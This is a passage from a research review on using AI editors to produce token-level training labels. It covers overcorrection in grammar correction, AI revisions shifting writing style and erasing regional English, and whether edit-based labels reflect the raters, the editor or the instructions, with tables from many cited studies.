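All nine are reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer. GPT-6 was the best at finding the first error an annotator had marked, but it changed more than 80% of the answers that an annotator had accepted. GPT-5.5 found fewer of the errors but left over half of the accepted answers alone. It scored highest, at 17.09%, on the benchmark's overall measure, which combines the second and fourth columns of figures.

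The main difficulty was choosing where to make a correction. When GPT-6 chose the same place as the annotator, it chose the same replacement about 65% of the time. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had similar rates.

If GPT-6 were the editor in one of the training methods described earlier, it would produce "wrong" labels on most answers that this group of annotators considered finished. Some of those labels might be justified, because the answers came from a StepFun model with 32 billion parameters, and a stronger model could notice a misdescribed detail in a picture that the annotator overlooked. Each case has only one person's verdict, so readers can't tell from the benchmark which changes fix real errors and which are needless, or how often a second person would have changed an accepted answer.

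The scoring is also strict. A model gets no credit if it starts its correction one token early or uses an equally good synonym. Output in the wrong format counts as a miss, which has little effect on GPT-6's score but considerably lowers the scores of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Step-3.7-Flash.

### How often two people choose the same token

To put these scores in context, Yang and colleagues collected four annotations of the first answer to each of 21 prompts, which gave 126 pairs to compare.

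| | Pairs of people | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Same first token | 30.95% | 0.20% |
| First corrections within four tokens of each other | 44.44% | 1.84% |
| Same replacement, when the place was the same | 69.44% | not reported |

People agreed far more often than by chance, so they were responding to something in the answers. But about seven in ten pairs started at different tokens. Only about a fifth of all pairs agreed on both the place and the replacement, which is not far above GPT-6's 15.83%.

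The two figures come from different answers, so they don't show that GPT-6 is nearly as close to a person as another person would be. The chance rate of 0.20% implies that answers in the smaller set were roughly 500 tokens long, while accepted answers in StepFun's image work averaged about 210. Longer answers offer more places to disagree, so people might have agreed more often on the benchmark's answers. The benchmark also includes answers that someone had already partly corrected. 21 prompts are too few for a precise estimate. Agreement on replacements may also be inflated, since everyone could choose from a list the model supplied.

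### Overcorrection in grammar

Grammar correction provides more evidence about needless changes, or overcorrection, because researchers have large collections of sentences that people have corrected. An early paper, *ChatGPT or Grammarly?* (2023), found in a human evaluation of 100 sentences that ChatGPT overcorrected more than the other systems, though it missed fewer errors and made fewer faulty corrections.

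The problem is worst in text with few mistakes. In *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction*, Goto, Sakai and Watanabe (2026) gave three small open models four example corrections and tested them on several kinds of English. The table shows how well the models' edits matched the reference corrections.

| Text | Gemma 2 (9B) | Llama 3.1 (8B) | Qwen3 (8B) |
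|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages, with few errors | precision 29.4%, recall 63.9% | precision 19.8%, recall 61.5% | precision 36.0%, recall 53.5% |
| Mostly learners' essays (BEA-2019) | precision 58.4%, recall 64.4% | precision 52.3%, recall 61.6% | precision 54.8%, recall 62.9% |
| Learners' sentences corrected for fluency (JFLEG) | precision 72.5%, recall 65.0% | precision 65.6%, recall 59.8% | precision 76.7%, recall 59.4% |

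Recall is similar in each row, but on web pages between 64% and 80% of the models' edits had no match in the reference. Part of the difference arises because JFLEG's reference corrections include fluency edits, which makes rewording more likely to match. Another part comes from remarks that models sometimes add, such as "Okay, this is the corrected sentence", which Goto and colleagues also count as overcorrection.

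Most of the pattern is what we would expect from arithmetic. If a share $e$ of phrases is faulty, and the editor changes faulty phrases at rate $d$ and acceptable ones at rate $s$, as before, the share of its changes that fall on real mistakes is

$$\frac{e\,d}{e\,d + (1-e)\,s}$$

Suppose an editor changes 60% of faulty phrases and 3% of acceptable ones. If one phrase in ten is faulty, 69% of its changes fall on real mistakes. If one phrase in a hundred is faulty, the share drops to 17%, even though the editor behaves the same way. A modern chatbot makes few language mistakes, so in this respect its answers are more like the web pages than the essays. An editor that seems restrained when it corrects a learner's writing could therefore produce mostly unjustified labels when it corrects a chatbot's.

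### Are the extra changes improvements?

An edit that doesn't match the human reference can still be a good one. In *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of LLMs for Grammatical Error Correction*, Labib, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 1,730 cases where a version of GPT-4o trained to correct grammatical errors differed from the reference. Two AI judges compared each correction with the reference, and people decided the 36% of cases where the judges disagreed. The model's correction was better in 35.61% of cases, the reference was better in 26.24%, and the two were equally valid in 38.15%.

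Rozovskaya and Roth (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Toward Robust Evaluation for Multilingual Grammatical Error Correction*, again using references that start from the system's output. This time language models wrote the references, and the resulting scores correlated well with scores based on human-written references. Across 14 benchmarks in 12 languages, fixed references had underestimated GPT-4 more than they underestimated older specialised systems. With the new references, GPT-4 outperformed those systems in almost every language.

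These findings support imitating an editor's text much more than penalising the words it removed, because neither comparison shows whether the original needed to change. Suppose a person leaves "about" alone and the editor changes it to "approximately". A judge could reasonably call the two versions equally valid, which would mean nothing was wrong with "about". A reference that starts from the editor's version would probably keep "approximately", so the scoring program would count the swap as a correct edit. The new text would pass both comparisons, but it would still be a mistake to label "about" as wrong.

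### How well does an instruction to edit minimally work?

*Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* compares instructions given to a model on the same 4,384 sentences, most of them from learners' essays. The simplest was to fix all grammatical and spelling errors. The next was "Make MINIMAL, PRECISE edits to fix errors. DO NOT rewrite or paraphrase," along with a short list of rules against improving fluency or style. Another added eight examples of human corrections.

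The last column below, calculated from precision and recall, gives the number of edits that matched nothing in the reference per 100 reference edits.

| Model and instruction | Precision | Recall | Unmatched edits per 100 reference edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, fix all errors | 57.6% | 51.1% | 38 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, minimal edits | 70.2% | 30.7% | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, minimal edits with examples | 66.1% | 40.6% | 21 |
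| Claude Sonnet 4.6, fix all errors | 49.6% | 53.8% | 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, minimal edits | 65.6% | 31.9% | 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, minimal edits with examples | 63.1% | 37.4% | 22 |
| Qwen3-8B, fix all errors | 45.3% | 46.9% | 57 |
| Qwen3-8B, minimal edits | 56.4% | 27.6% | 21 |
| Qwen3-8B, minimal edits with examples | 58.1% | 30.1% | 22 |

The minimal-edit instruction removed 62% to 69% of the unmatched edits but also about 40% of the matched ones, so the models became more cautious overall and only somewhat more selective. For edit labels this is probably worthwhile, since a missed mistake does less harm than a needless penalty. But 30% of Claude Opus 4.6's remaining edits still had no match, even though the text was learners' writing, where real mistakes are common.

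A model can make about the right number of edits and still edit the wrong sentences or words. Annotators found errors in roughly two-thirds of these sentences, and Gemini 3.1-Pro, prompted with the examples and ERRANT's list of 25 error types, changed about the same share. But 41% of its edits did not match the annotators', and it missed nearly half of the edits they made.

Adding the list of error types to the instruction helped Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1-Pro but made the other commercial models slightly worse. The list includes adverb choice, so changing "about" to "approximately" could seem to be allowed. For Google's models, the researchers developed a special prompt that replaced the list with plain directions about what to fix and what to leave alone, and dropped the open-ended categories of word choice. On a separate test set, this prompt and batches of 15 sentences raised Gemini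 3.1-Pro's precision to 82%, from 53% with the simplest instruction. The researchers had chosen the prompt from about a hundred candidates by comparing each one's output with human corrections, so it was tailored to those annotators' standard.

Giving a model many sentences in one request also made it edit less. Qwen3-8B left 81% of sentences unchanged when given 120 at a time, up from 44% when given one at a time. Its precision rose from 55% to 66%, but its recall fell from 33% to 11%, so it missed most errors. The researchers suspect that a longer prompt spreads the model's attention more thinly, but they did not test this.

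Telling a model not to overcorrect isn't always enough. *Leveraging What's Overfixed* (2025) prompted three OpenAI models to avoid unnecessary changes while combining a heavily corrected version of a sentence with a lightly corrected one. Recall rose, but precision fell. Well-chosen examples may work better. *Encode Errors* (2026) chose examples to suit each sentence and reduced Llama 3.1's false corrections in Romanian from 1,603 to 1,153, with little change in the number of errors it fixed.

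Models don't fully follow even a much narrower instruction. To prepare training data, *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* asked a Llama model with 70 billion parameters to adjust only the spaces in corrected sentences. The model changed other things in 6% to 8% of them. A person checked 284 of these altered sentences from each of three datasets. Between 72% and 81% of the alterations fixed real mistakes that the human correctors had left, while 10% to 13% introduced an error or failed to fix one. Even so, a developer who relied on the instruction would have been wrong about what the model would change.

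The prompts used to train chatbots on edits give the editor more freedom than any of these. Xu and colleagues also asked Claude 2 for a more helpful response, and almost any rewording might seem helpful. The grammar results therefore probably overstate how well such an instruction restrains the editor. A developer can avoid the problem when a program can check the requirement. In Yakovleva and colleagues' method, the editor can be a script that finds the first place where a model breaks a rule, for example by reasoning in the wrong language. Such a script does not need to replace one good word with another.

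### Training an editor to hold back

Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of a particular task, restrains an editor more effectively than an instruction alone. *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* fine-tuned Gemma 2, an open Google model, on sentences that people had corrected. The choice of examples had a large effect:

| Training examples | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
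| Only sentences that contained errors | 60.7% | 58.8% |
| The same, plus sentences that needed no correction | 69.0% | 57.1% |
| The same, plus corrected sentences presented as needing no further change | 71.4% | 53.4% |

An AI editor trained only on faulty sentences learns to always change something. If its training also includes correct sentences, it learns that it can leave a text unchanged.

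The researchers then tried a schedule in which the model learned from faulty sentences first and correct ones last. They could adjust how cautious the editor was by changing the learning rate in the last stage alone. The learning rate controls how much each training step changes the model. Raising it from the lowest rate they tried to the highest increased precision from 66% to 80% but reduced recall from 58% to 25%.

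At one of the intermediate settings, the model had 74% precision and 50% recall, with about 18 unmatched edits per 100 reference edits. Claude Opus 4.6, given examples and an instruction to make minimal edits, made slightly more unmatched edits and found fewer of the errors on nearly the same sentences. So a 9-billion-parameter model trained to make minimal edits followed the annotators more closely than a much more capable model that was only prompted to do so.

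Fine-tuning doesn't restrain every kind of edit equally. Labib and colleagues trained GPT-4o on similar data, which raised its $F_{0.5}$, the combined score that favours precision, from 45.9 to 66.0. Judged against the reference, only 7% of the trained model's spelling changes were false, compared with over 50% of the adjectives and adverbs it added. Labib and colleagues suggest that models pick up a tendency to elaborate from their pretraining text, where such words are common. The simplest labelling rule would count every added adverb as right.

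Fine-tuning improves an editor's precision partly by reducing needless changes and partly by teaching it the habits of the annotators who corrected the training sentences. The researchers who trained Gemma 2 acknowledge that aiming for the highest score might count as overfitting to one test set and measure, but they add that users may want a particular style of correction. A developer who wanted the same restraint in an editor of chatbot answers would need a large collection of answers reviewed by human editors, including many they had left unchanged. Yang and colleagues are developing a correction model trained on this kind of data.

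## Does training on an AI's edits pass on the AI's style?

AI models that revise text tend to make its words longer, its vocabulary more varied and its tone more formal. An editor's random changes largely cancel out over many answers, but a consistent habit repeatedly penalises the same words, and training can turn even a slight preference into a large change in the model's behaviour. There is less direct evidence that trained models take on their editor's style, because researchers who trained models on edits mostly measured the quality of the answers rather than their style.

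### How models change a story

In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 personal stories, including Reddit posts and transcripts of people talking. Each model worked under three separate instructions: improve the story while preserving its meaning, just rewrite it, or improve it while preserving the author's voice and emotional tone.

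Under the first instruction, all three models moved all 13 measured features of style in the same direction. The table shows some of them.

| Feature | Average change |
|---|---|
| Dashes | +326% |
| Commas | +67% |
| Variety of vocabulary | +53% |
| Words for emotions | +14% |
| Average word length | +8.5% |
| First-person pronouns | −9% |
| Contractions | −31% |

The share of stories with at least one dash rose from 26% to 72%. In one story about a break-up, GPT-5.4 changed "We'd been friends" to "We had been friends" and "I'm absolutely broken" to "I am absolutely broken". Both originals were good English, but a program comparing the two versions would label the contractions wrong.

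Chance explains little of this. When van Nuenen had the models rewrite 50 stories three times each, the measurements agreed closely, with a median correlation of 0.83 between attempts. Changing the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words barely changed the pattern. The three models differed mainly in the size of the shift, which averaged 0.60 standard deviations for GPT-5.4 and 1.45 for Gemini.

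Asking the models to rewrite a text rather than improve it made little difference. Asking them to preserve the author's voice reduced the average shift by 32%. This instruction cut the changes in word length and emotional vocabulary by about 55% and nearly stopped the overall loss of contractions. But it reduced the loss of first-person pronouns and of function words, such as "the" and "of", by only 10% to 15%.

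### Do people revise in the same direction?

A rewrite gives a model far more freedom than a minimal edit, and people also change a text's style when they revise it. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) compared human and AI revisions of the same essays in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 86 university students wrote about self-driving cars, received an expert's advice and revised their drafts. The researchers gave the original drafts and the same advice to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku.

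The students' revisions typically changed the share of any part of speech by less than 5%. The models changed it much more, even when the researchers told them to make only necessary corrections:

| Instruction to the models | Adjectives | Pronouns |
|---|---|---|
| Improve the essay generally | up 57–90% | down 40–60% |
| Make only necessary corrections | up 40–87% | down 31–56% |

Abdulhai and colleagues also placed the drafts and revisions on a map where texts with similar meanings lie close together. The students' revisions were a short distance from their drafts, in various directions, while the models' revisions were further away and mostly in the same direction.

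The comparison has some weaknesses. The expert's advice covered content as well as wording, so following it could require the models to make more than corrections. The students were revising their own work and may have been reluctant to change it. All the essays were on one topic. Part of the fall in pronouns could also come from added text with few of them, in which case the labels would reward new words more than they penalised old ones.

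Some edits changed the meaning as well as the style. One student argued that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons. Claude Haiku, asked to fix only the grammar, reversed the claim by writing that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. A program comparing the two versions would label "perks" and "cons" wrong, although the student had said what they meant.

### Regional English and cultural detail

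A habit of standardising English affects some writers more than others. *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?* (Navneet, Chandra and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of "Kindly do the needful & revert back at the earliest", an ordinary request in Indian office English. AI revision turns it into "Please complete the task & respond promptly."

One paper tested five small open models by asking them to make texts more professional and grammatically correct, then counted which Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian expressions survived. The models removed 71.5% of politeness markers, such as "kindly" and the Singaporean "lah", 56.3% of grammatical features, such as "discuss about", and 37.1% of regional vocabulary, such as "prepone" (to move to an earlier time). Asking for "professional" text probably caused some of these removals. The paper also reports an average loss of only about 10% and doesn't explain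 how this fits with the figures for each category, so the order of the categories is more reliable than the percentages. Asking the models to preserve regional expressions reduced that average loss by 29%.

AI rewriting also makes a writer's native language harder to detect. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) used programs that predict an author's native language from the English abstract of a research paper. The programs were less accurate on abstracts that an AI had rewritten, whichever of the tested models did the rewriting. They missed more of the abstracts by Chinese authors, but were right more often when they did attribute an abstract to a Chinese author, which suggests that the most distinctive features survived.

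*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) studied 118 people in India and the United States, some of whom received suggestions from an AI as they typed. A program could tell Indian from American essays 90.6% of the time without suggestions and 83.5% with them. For emails requesting time off, which gave people little reason to mention their culture, the figure dropped from 82.9% to 60%. Grammatical errors decreased by similar amounts in both groups, so the researchers concluded that correcting second-language mistakes could not by itself explain why the two groups' writing became more alike.

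The suggestions moved Indian writing towards American writing more than the reverse, although both effects were small. They also changed what people wrote about. Without suggestions, Indian participants often described the religious side of the festival of Diwali, including the worship of the goddess Laxmi, but with suggestions they tended to write about sweets, gifts and family gatherings. People could decline suggestions, and they declined almost 88% of them. When a model is trained on edits, nobody accepts or declines each edit unless the developer adds that step.

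### Was "samoosa" a mistake?

The editor in *TLCR* was GPT-4. In *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 and an older model defaulted to "standard" English when they replied to people writing in ten varieties of the language. They studied replies rather than edits, but an editor with the same tendency would penalise regional words during training.

The classifier trained on GPT-4's edits marked the word "samoosa" as bad in an answer to "What are samosas?" and favoured "samosa" in another answer. The researchers suspected that "samoosa" was a spelling error. However, ejozi.co.za's *Samoosas*, a page about South African food, uses that spelling and attributes the extra "o" to the Indian immigrants who brought the pastry to Africa. The classifier therefore penalised a spelling that is correct in South Africa.

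The penalty is defensible here because the question used "samosas", and a careful human editor might also prefer an answer that matched. The evidence of bias would be stronger if the classifier still marked "samoosas" as bad when someone asked, "What are samoosas?"

The source of the classifier's preference is also unclear. GPT-4 may have replaced "samoosa" in the training data, or the classifier may have learned a pattern from GPT-4's corrections of real misspellings and applied it to an unfamiliar word. In the second case, an editor's habits could affect regional words that the editor never changed. *TLCR* acknowledges that the classifier is biased and attributes the bias to the difficulty of defining what people prefer.

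### When a habit becomes a reward

Suppose the policy uses "about" and "approximately" equally often, and both are always acceptable. One editor has no preference and replaces each word with the other in 5% of cases. A second editor replaces "about" with "approximately" in 10% of cases and never does the reverse. Both make the same number of needless changes.

If each removed word gets a reward of −1, a word that the editor removes at rate $s$ has an expected reward of $-s$. Over $n$ uses, the average typically differs from this by about

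$$\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}$$

The table shows how far the average reward for "about" falls below that for "approximately".

| Uses of each word | Editor with no preference | Editor that prefers "approximately" |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0, give or take 0.03 | 0.10, give or take 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 0, give or take 0.003 | 0.10, give or take 0.003 |

More data removes the accidental differences the first editor produces and makes the second editor's preference clearer. The two editors overcorrect at the same rate, so that rate alone doesn't show how far an editor will push a policy.

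The policy's response can also be much larger than the preference. Reinforcement learning favours whichever word earns more, so with nothing to restrain it, the policy would eventually stop writing "about", even though the second editor left the word alone 90% of the time. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, based on the KL divergence. If nothing later in the answer depends on the choice of word, the best policy under this penalty gives a word $v$ the probability

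$$\pi(v) \propto \pi_0(v)\, e^{r(v)/\lambda}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $r(v)$ is the word's average reward and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. *TLCR* used a strength of 0.1. At that strength, the second editor's preference reduces the odds of "about" by a factor of $e^{-1}$, or 0.37, and the share of "about" among the two words falls from 50% to 27%. If the editor replaced "about" 30% of the time, the share would fall to about 5%. Training may stop well before it reaches these values.

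The same applies to an editor's useful habits. An editor that reliably corrects a common false claim also produces a consistent penalty against that claim, which is the purpose of the method.

Using editing models from several companies would help cancel habits that differ between them, such as when one uses "roughly" and another uses "around". It would not remove the shifts that van Nuenen measured, since all three companies' models moved the stories the same way.

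### What if the policy already writes like its editor?

Most of these measurements come from human writing, but an editor model usually revises an AI's answer. That answer may already be formal and contain few contractions, which leaves less to change. The stories offer some support for this, since the loss of contractions was large in transcripts of speech, smaller in Reddit posts and very small in written recollections.

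An AI editor that shares the model's style may leave in habits that a person would remove. For *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024) hired professional writers to edit 1,057 paragraphs by three older models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1). The writers agreed on which habits were undesirable, including clichés and unnecessary explanation, and the researchers sorted these into seven categories. None of the three models wrote better than the others.

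If an editor model has the same habits as the model it edits, it may leave a cliché unchanged. The cliché then counts as neutral, so training doesn't discourage it. The editor can also add clichés of its own, which count as right because it inserted them. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that automatic editing showed promise, but experts largely preferred text that other experts had edited.

### Does light editing protect the policy's style?

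*Beyond Imitation* argues that its revisions preserve the trained model's own style. The revisions took about 39 editing operations on average, compared with about 76 for the reference answers. A version of the model trained directly on the reference answers averaged 31.1 over the seven measures, while the version trained on revisions averaged 34.9.

This is good evidence that a policy learns more from a target close to its own writing. It doesn't establish that the policy keeps its own style, because none of the seven measures was designed to track features such as formality or word choice.

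Thirty-nine operations is also a lot for a light edit. ChatGPT's output averaged 143 tokens per example, so if the operations are counted in tokens, there was roughly one for every four tokens it wrote. Halving the number of edits would halve the strength of the habit only if the edits that express the editor's taste also fell by half.

FIGA's loss function weakens the argument further because it gives a weight of 0 to the words ChatGPT kept, which are the ones that carry over Alpaca's style. The policy still learns the new words in the context of the kept ones, so the changes may stay closer to what Alpaca would write.

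Some of those changes were also deliberate synonym swaps. Where Alpaca's answer lacked detail, the researchers told ChatGPT to add material from the reference and, if necessary, to replace "any synonymous content" with the reference's wording. If the reference used "approximately", ChatGPT could replace "about" with it even though "about" was already correct. For badly structured answers, they told it to rephrase the answer using the reference's structure.

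The references came from several collections, two of which contained answers by ChatGPT, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. OpenAI's models could therefore influence the labels through both the editor and the references it copied from. Other collections included human writing, so the references did not have a single style.

### What trained models have picked up

The clearest case of a trained model taking on a stylistic habit comes from He and colleagues, whose policy wrote responses about half as long after learning from a reviser that tended to shorten correct answers. They did not separately test whether the reviser's habit caused the change, and training can shorten answers for other reasons.

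*TLCR* provides broader but less specific evidence. It scored several policies with the classifier that had learned from GPT-4's edits. The policy trained on that classifier's rewards scored highest, well above one trained by ordinary PPO on the raters' original pairs. So the policy learned to write words that the classifier scores highly. But the score combines corrected facts, safer content, spelling and taste, and we can't tell from the total how much each contributed.

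To isolate the editor's influence, researchers would need to change only the editor. *Beyond Imitation* used ChatGPT for all its revisions and *TLCR* used GPT-4, so neither can separate the editor's effects from the method's. Chen and colleagues compared rewriters of different sizes, but they measured accuracy on questions with known answers rather than style.

A fairly simple experiment could test whether an editor's style passes to the model. Two editors with measurably different habits would revise the same answers under the same instructions, and the same program would extract both sets of edits. Researchers would train one copy of a policy on the labels from each editor's edits, then count contractions, long words and regional spellings in the copies' answers to new questions. They could also train a third copy on labels from a person who had reversed an editor's needless changes but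 kept its corrections. If each of the first two copies shifted toward its editor's habits and the third shifted less, the difference would measure how much style the labels had passed on.

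## Do the labels carry the raters' preferences or the editor's?

In the methods published so far, the labels probably carry more of the editor's preferences than the raters'. Raters decide which responses count as rejected, and some methods also show the editor a response that raters preferred. But the editor chooses which words to change, following instructions that somebody else wrote, so one could argue that the main source of the labels is the raters, the editor, or whoever wrote the instructions.

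### The case for the raters

An edit may simply spell out what a rater has already decided. A rater who compares two responses usually has reasons, but the dataset records only which response won. If an editor sees both responses and moves the rejected one towards the chosen one, the words it changes should be the ones that mattered to the rater. *TLCR* shows GPT-4 the chosen response for this reason. According to the paper, good human preference is difficult to define, and the example makes the task less ambiguous.

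*Beyond Imitation* gave its editor, ChatGPT, even less freedom in some cases. When an answer lacked detail, ChatGPT was told to add only information found in the answer or the reference. It could choose which details to copy, but only from a reference that a reward model had scored highly.

One result in *TLCR* supports this view. *TLCR* trained an ordinary reward model on the raters' original pairs and used it to score several policies. The policy trained directly on that reward model scored 4.28, and the policy trained on the classifier's token rewards scored 4.13, although its training never used that reward model. GPT-4's edits therefore led to the kind of text the raters' choices favour.

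But a third policy, which learned from the same edits with rewards fixed at −1, 0 or +1, scored only 3.04. The way the researchers turned labels into numbers therefore strongly affected how well the raters' preferences came through. GPT-4 might also have made similar edits without seeing the chosen responses, since raters and editors both tend to like correct and relevant answers. Repeating the experiment with the chosen responses hidden would show how much they influenced GPT-4's edits.

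### One choice, several possible edits

The case for the editor is that a rater's choice shows which response is better, and the editor has to supply the reason.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected HH-RLHF, a widely used set of human comparisons. HH-RLHF supplied all of *TLCR*'s response pairs and some of FIGA's prompts and references. The instructions for raters include a question about introducing a new dog to a cat. One sample answer states that 70% of people with several pets have problems, then recommends feeding the animals side by side, a technique that it says "always has great results". A better answer recommends introducing them slowly, giving each a safe place and seeing a professional if serious problems arise.

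Suppose a rater prefers the better answer, and an editor then revises the other one. All of these edits are consistent with the rater's choice:

| Edit | Words labelled wrong | Presumed reason for the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the statistic | The claim about 70% of owners | The figure is invented |
| Change "always" to "often" | "always" | The answer is overconfident |
| Replace the feeding advice with a slow introduction | The feeding advice | The advice is bad |
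| Add a suggestion to see a professional | None | The answer leaves something out |

A thorough editor might make all four changes, but the rater may have noticed only one fault, or may just have liked the calmer tone of the other answer. An editor told to change as little as possible might stop early, and where it stops determines which words training will penalise.

A rough calculation shows how much the rater leaves open. A choice between two responses carries at most one bit of information. If an editor changes each of 100 tokens independently with a probability of 10%, the labels on those tokens carry

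$$-100\,\big(0.1\log_2 0.1 + 0.9\log_2 0.9\big) \approx 47 \text{ bits}$$

Real edits come in clusters, so the true figure is lower, but it will usually be far more than one bit. An editor that sees the chosen response has much more information, but in HH-RLHF a language model wrote that response and the rater only picked it.

Raters can also choose only between the responses they are shown. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which the preferences of 15,000 people in five countries varied considerably more than those of 21 language models. If both responses to a prompt take the same approach, a rater who wanted a different approach cannot express that preference.

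The case that the labels carry the editor's preferences is strongest for the method of Xu and colleagues, because Claude 2 never saw the chosen response. Raters only determined which of the two responses Claude 2 revised. Those raters may not have been human, since the pairs came from AlpacaFarm, a framework for simulating human feedback, and the paper doesn't specify whether people or simulated raters had compared them.

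Xu and colleagues also report that a reward model trained on the edited pairs gave the better response a higher score 85.2% of the time, compared with 58.2% for one trained on the original pairs. They conclude that editing produces better data, but they don't explain who decided which evaluation responses were better. If each reward model was tested on its own kind of pair, the result may only mean that one editor's habits are easier to predict than many raters' choices.

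### When the rater and the editor disagree

Cases where the raters' preferences conflict with the editor's standards would be especially informative. Bai and colleagues found that their raters often preferred responses containing web links that didn't work. If an editor were given such a response as the chosen one, it could follow the raters and add a dead link, or follow its own standards and leave the link out. Leaving it out would give better labels, but they would no longer reflect what the raters preferred.

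Late in the project, one group of Anthropic's raters could edit a response instead of just choosing between two. Anthropic assumed that the edits were improvements, as Xu and colleagues later did with Claude 2, and stored each edited version as better than the original. These edits affected less than 10% of a batch of about 22,000 comparisons. Researchers could have an AI editor revise the same original responses and check how often it changed the words that the raters had changed.

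### The case for the instructions

Whoever defines what counts as an improvement may have more influence than either the raters or the editor. *Beyond Imitation* derived its four categories of fault from a reading of weak answers. The category ChatGPT picked for an answer determined which prompt it followed when revising. If it classified the answer about the dog and cat as inaccurate, it would follow a prompt to replace the false content. If it picked poor structure, it would follow a prompt to rephrase the answer, and many harmless words could be labelled "wrong".

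The trained policy improved in these categories. Three people checked the answers it gave to 20 prompts before and after training. The share of answers that lacked detail fell from 35% to 10%, and the share with inaccuracies fell from 20% to 5%. We would expect this if the instructions determined what the policy learned. But most raters and editors also want accurate and detailed answers, so the result doesn't distinguish between the three explanations.

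Raters work under instructions too. Bai and colleagues largely let their raters decide what "helpful" meant, but told them that lying isn't helpful and, in the longer instructions, warned them about invented statistics and unnecessary chatter. When a rater rejects the answer with the 70% figure, the preference may therefore be partly Anthropic's.

Instructions influence the edits most when they name a specific fault. They have much less influence on the choice between "about" and "approximately", which neither FIGA's prompts nor Xu and colleagues' request for a more helpful response covers. The editor makes such choices itself, unless it copies the wording of a reference.

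### A test that swaps the raters and the editor

Researchers could measure each influence by changing the raters while keeping the editor, and then changing the editor while keeping the raters. A direct version would work like this:

1. Two groups of raters rank three or more responses to each prompt.
2. The researchers keep the prompts where both groups put the same response last but disagree about the best one.
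3. An editor revises the last-placed response twice, once with each group's favourite in view.
4. A second editor does the same, under the same instructions.
5. One comparison program labels the tokens of the last-placed response in all four cases.

With only two responses per prompt, groups that disagreed would reject different texts, and there would be no shared tokens to compare. Let $L(R,E)$ be the labels that result from raters $R$ and editor $E$, and let $d$ be the share of tokens whose labels differ between two sets. Then

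$$\Delta_{\text{raters}} = d\big(L(R_1,E_1),\,L(R_2,E_1)\big)$$

$$\Delta_{\text{editor}} = d\big(L(R_1,E_1),\,L(R_1,E_2)\big)$$

An editor model may make different changes when it repeats the same job, so the researchers would need to measure that difference, $d_0$, as a baseline. Suppose repeating the job changed 2% of the labels, replacing the raters changed 5%, and replacing the editor changed 12%. The editor would then have more influence on the labels than the raters. The researchers could compare two versions of the instructions in the same way.

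The choice of which editors and raters to swap could easily bias the result. Two models from the same company may edit alike, and two groups of raters with similar backgrounds may choose alike, so a fair test would need several editors and several groups of raters.

In the method of Xu and colleagues, the editor doesn't see either group's favourite, so changing the raters can't alter the labels by more than chance. In *TLCR*, changing the raters could have a large effect if GPT-4 copies a lot from the chosen response, or a small one if it mostly fixes what it would have fixed anyway. The effect is harder to predict for FIGA because some of its references came from collections of AI-written answers that no rater had compared.

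Raters also decide which texts the editor receives, and this version of the test leaves that out. To include this influence, researchers could let each group choose the rejected responses, train a separate token-scoring network on each resulting set of edits, and compare the networks' rewards for the same new answers.

### Experiments that change one side

Some existing experiments resemble parts of this test. Among the edit methods, *Beyond Imitation* comes closest. It trained one policy on each of two sets of 3,971 examples. One set came only from collections of human preferences and the other from ordinary instruction data, and ChatGPT was the editor for both. The policies averaged 30.5 and 32.8, respectively, over the seven measures, so the source of the prompts and references made a difference even with the same editor. But the sets differed in their questions as well as their references,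 and the measures covered quality rather than which words got which labels.

Ali and colleagues varied the raters and used no editor. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses from a shared pool, and trained seven models on the ratings of different groups. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised the models' emotional awareness by 5.0 percentage points, and training on White participants' ratings instead of Black participants' raised it by 4.7 points. Training on women's ratings instead of men's improved their toxicity results by 3.4 points.

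Technical choices had even larger effects. Keeping every rater's answer reduced toxicity about 53% more than taking a majority vote did. Raters within each group often disagreed about toxicity, with agreement between 0.33 and 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This may be one reason why swapping the groups had a modest effect.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, kept the human preferences the same and changed the model that learned from them, comparing reward models built on Meta's Llama language models with others built on Google's Gemma models. Two of these reward models came from the same developer and were trained on the same preference data. Given the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", while the one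 built on Llama gave its highest scores to variants of "Freedom".

The pattern held more widely. Among their ten highest-scoring words, Gemma-based reward models had an average of five about relationships and none about personal achievement or freedom. For Llama-based models, the averages were 3.7 and 2.3. When the researchers trained their own reward models on identical data, the difference reappeared and was hard to remove with more training.

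*RewardBench 2* (2025) reports a similar finding about whole responses. Reward models slightly favoured text by the language model they were built on, whichever preference data they were trained on. The data also mattered, since reward models trained on the Tulu project's preference data favoured Tulu models' responses more than those trained on another dataset did.

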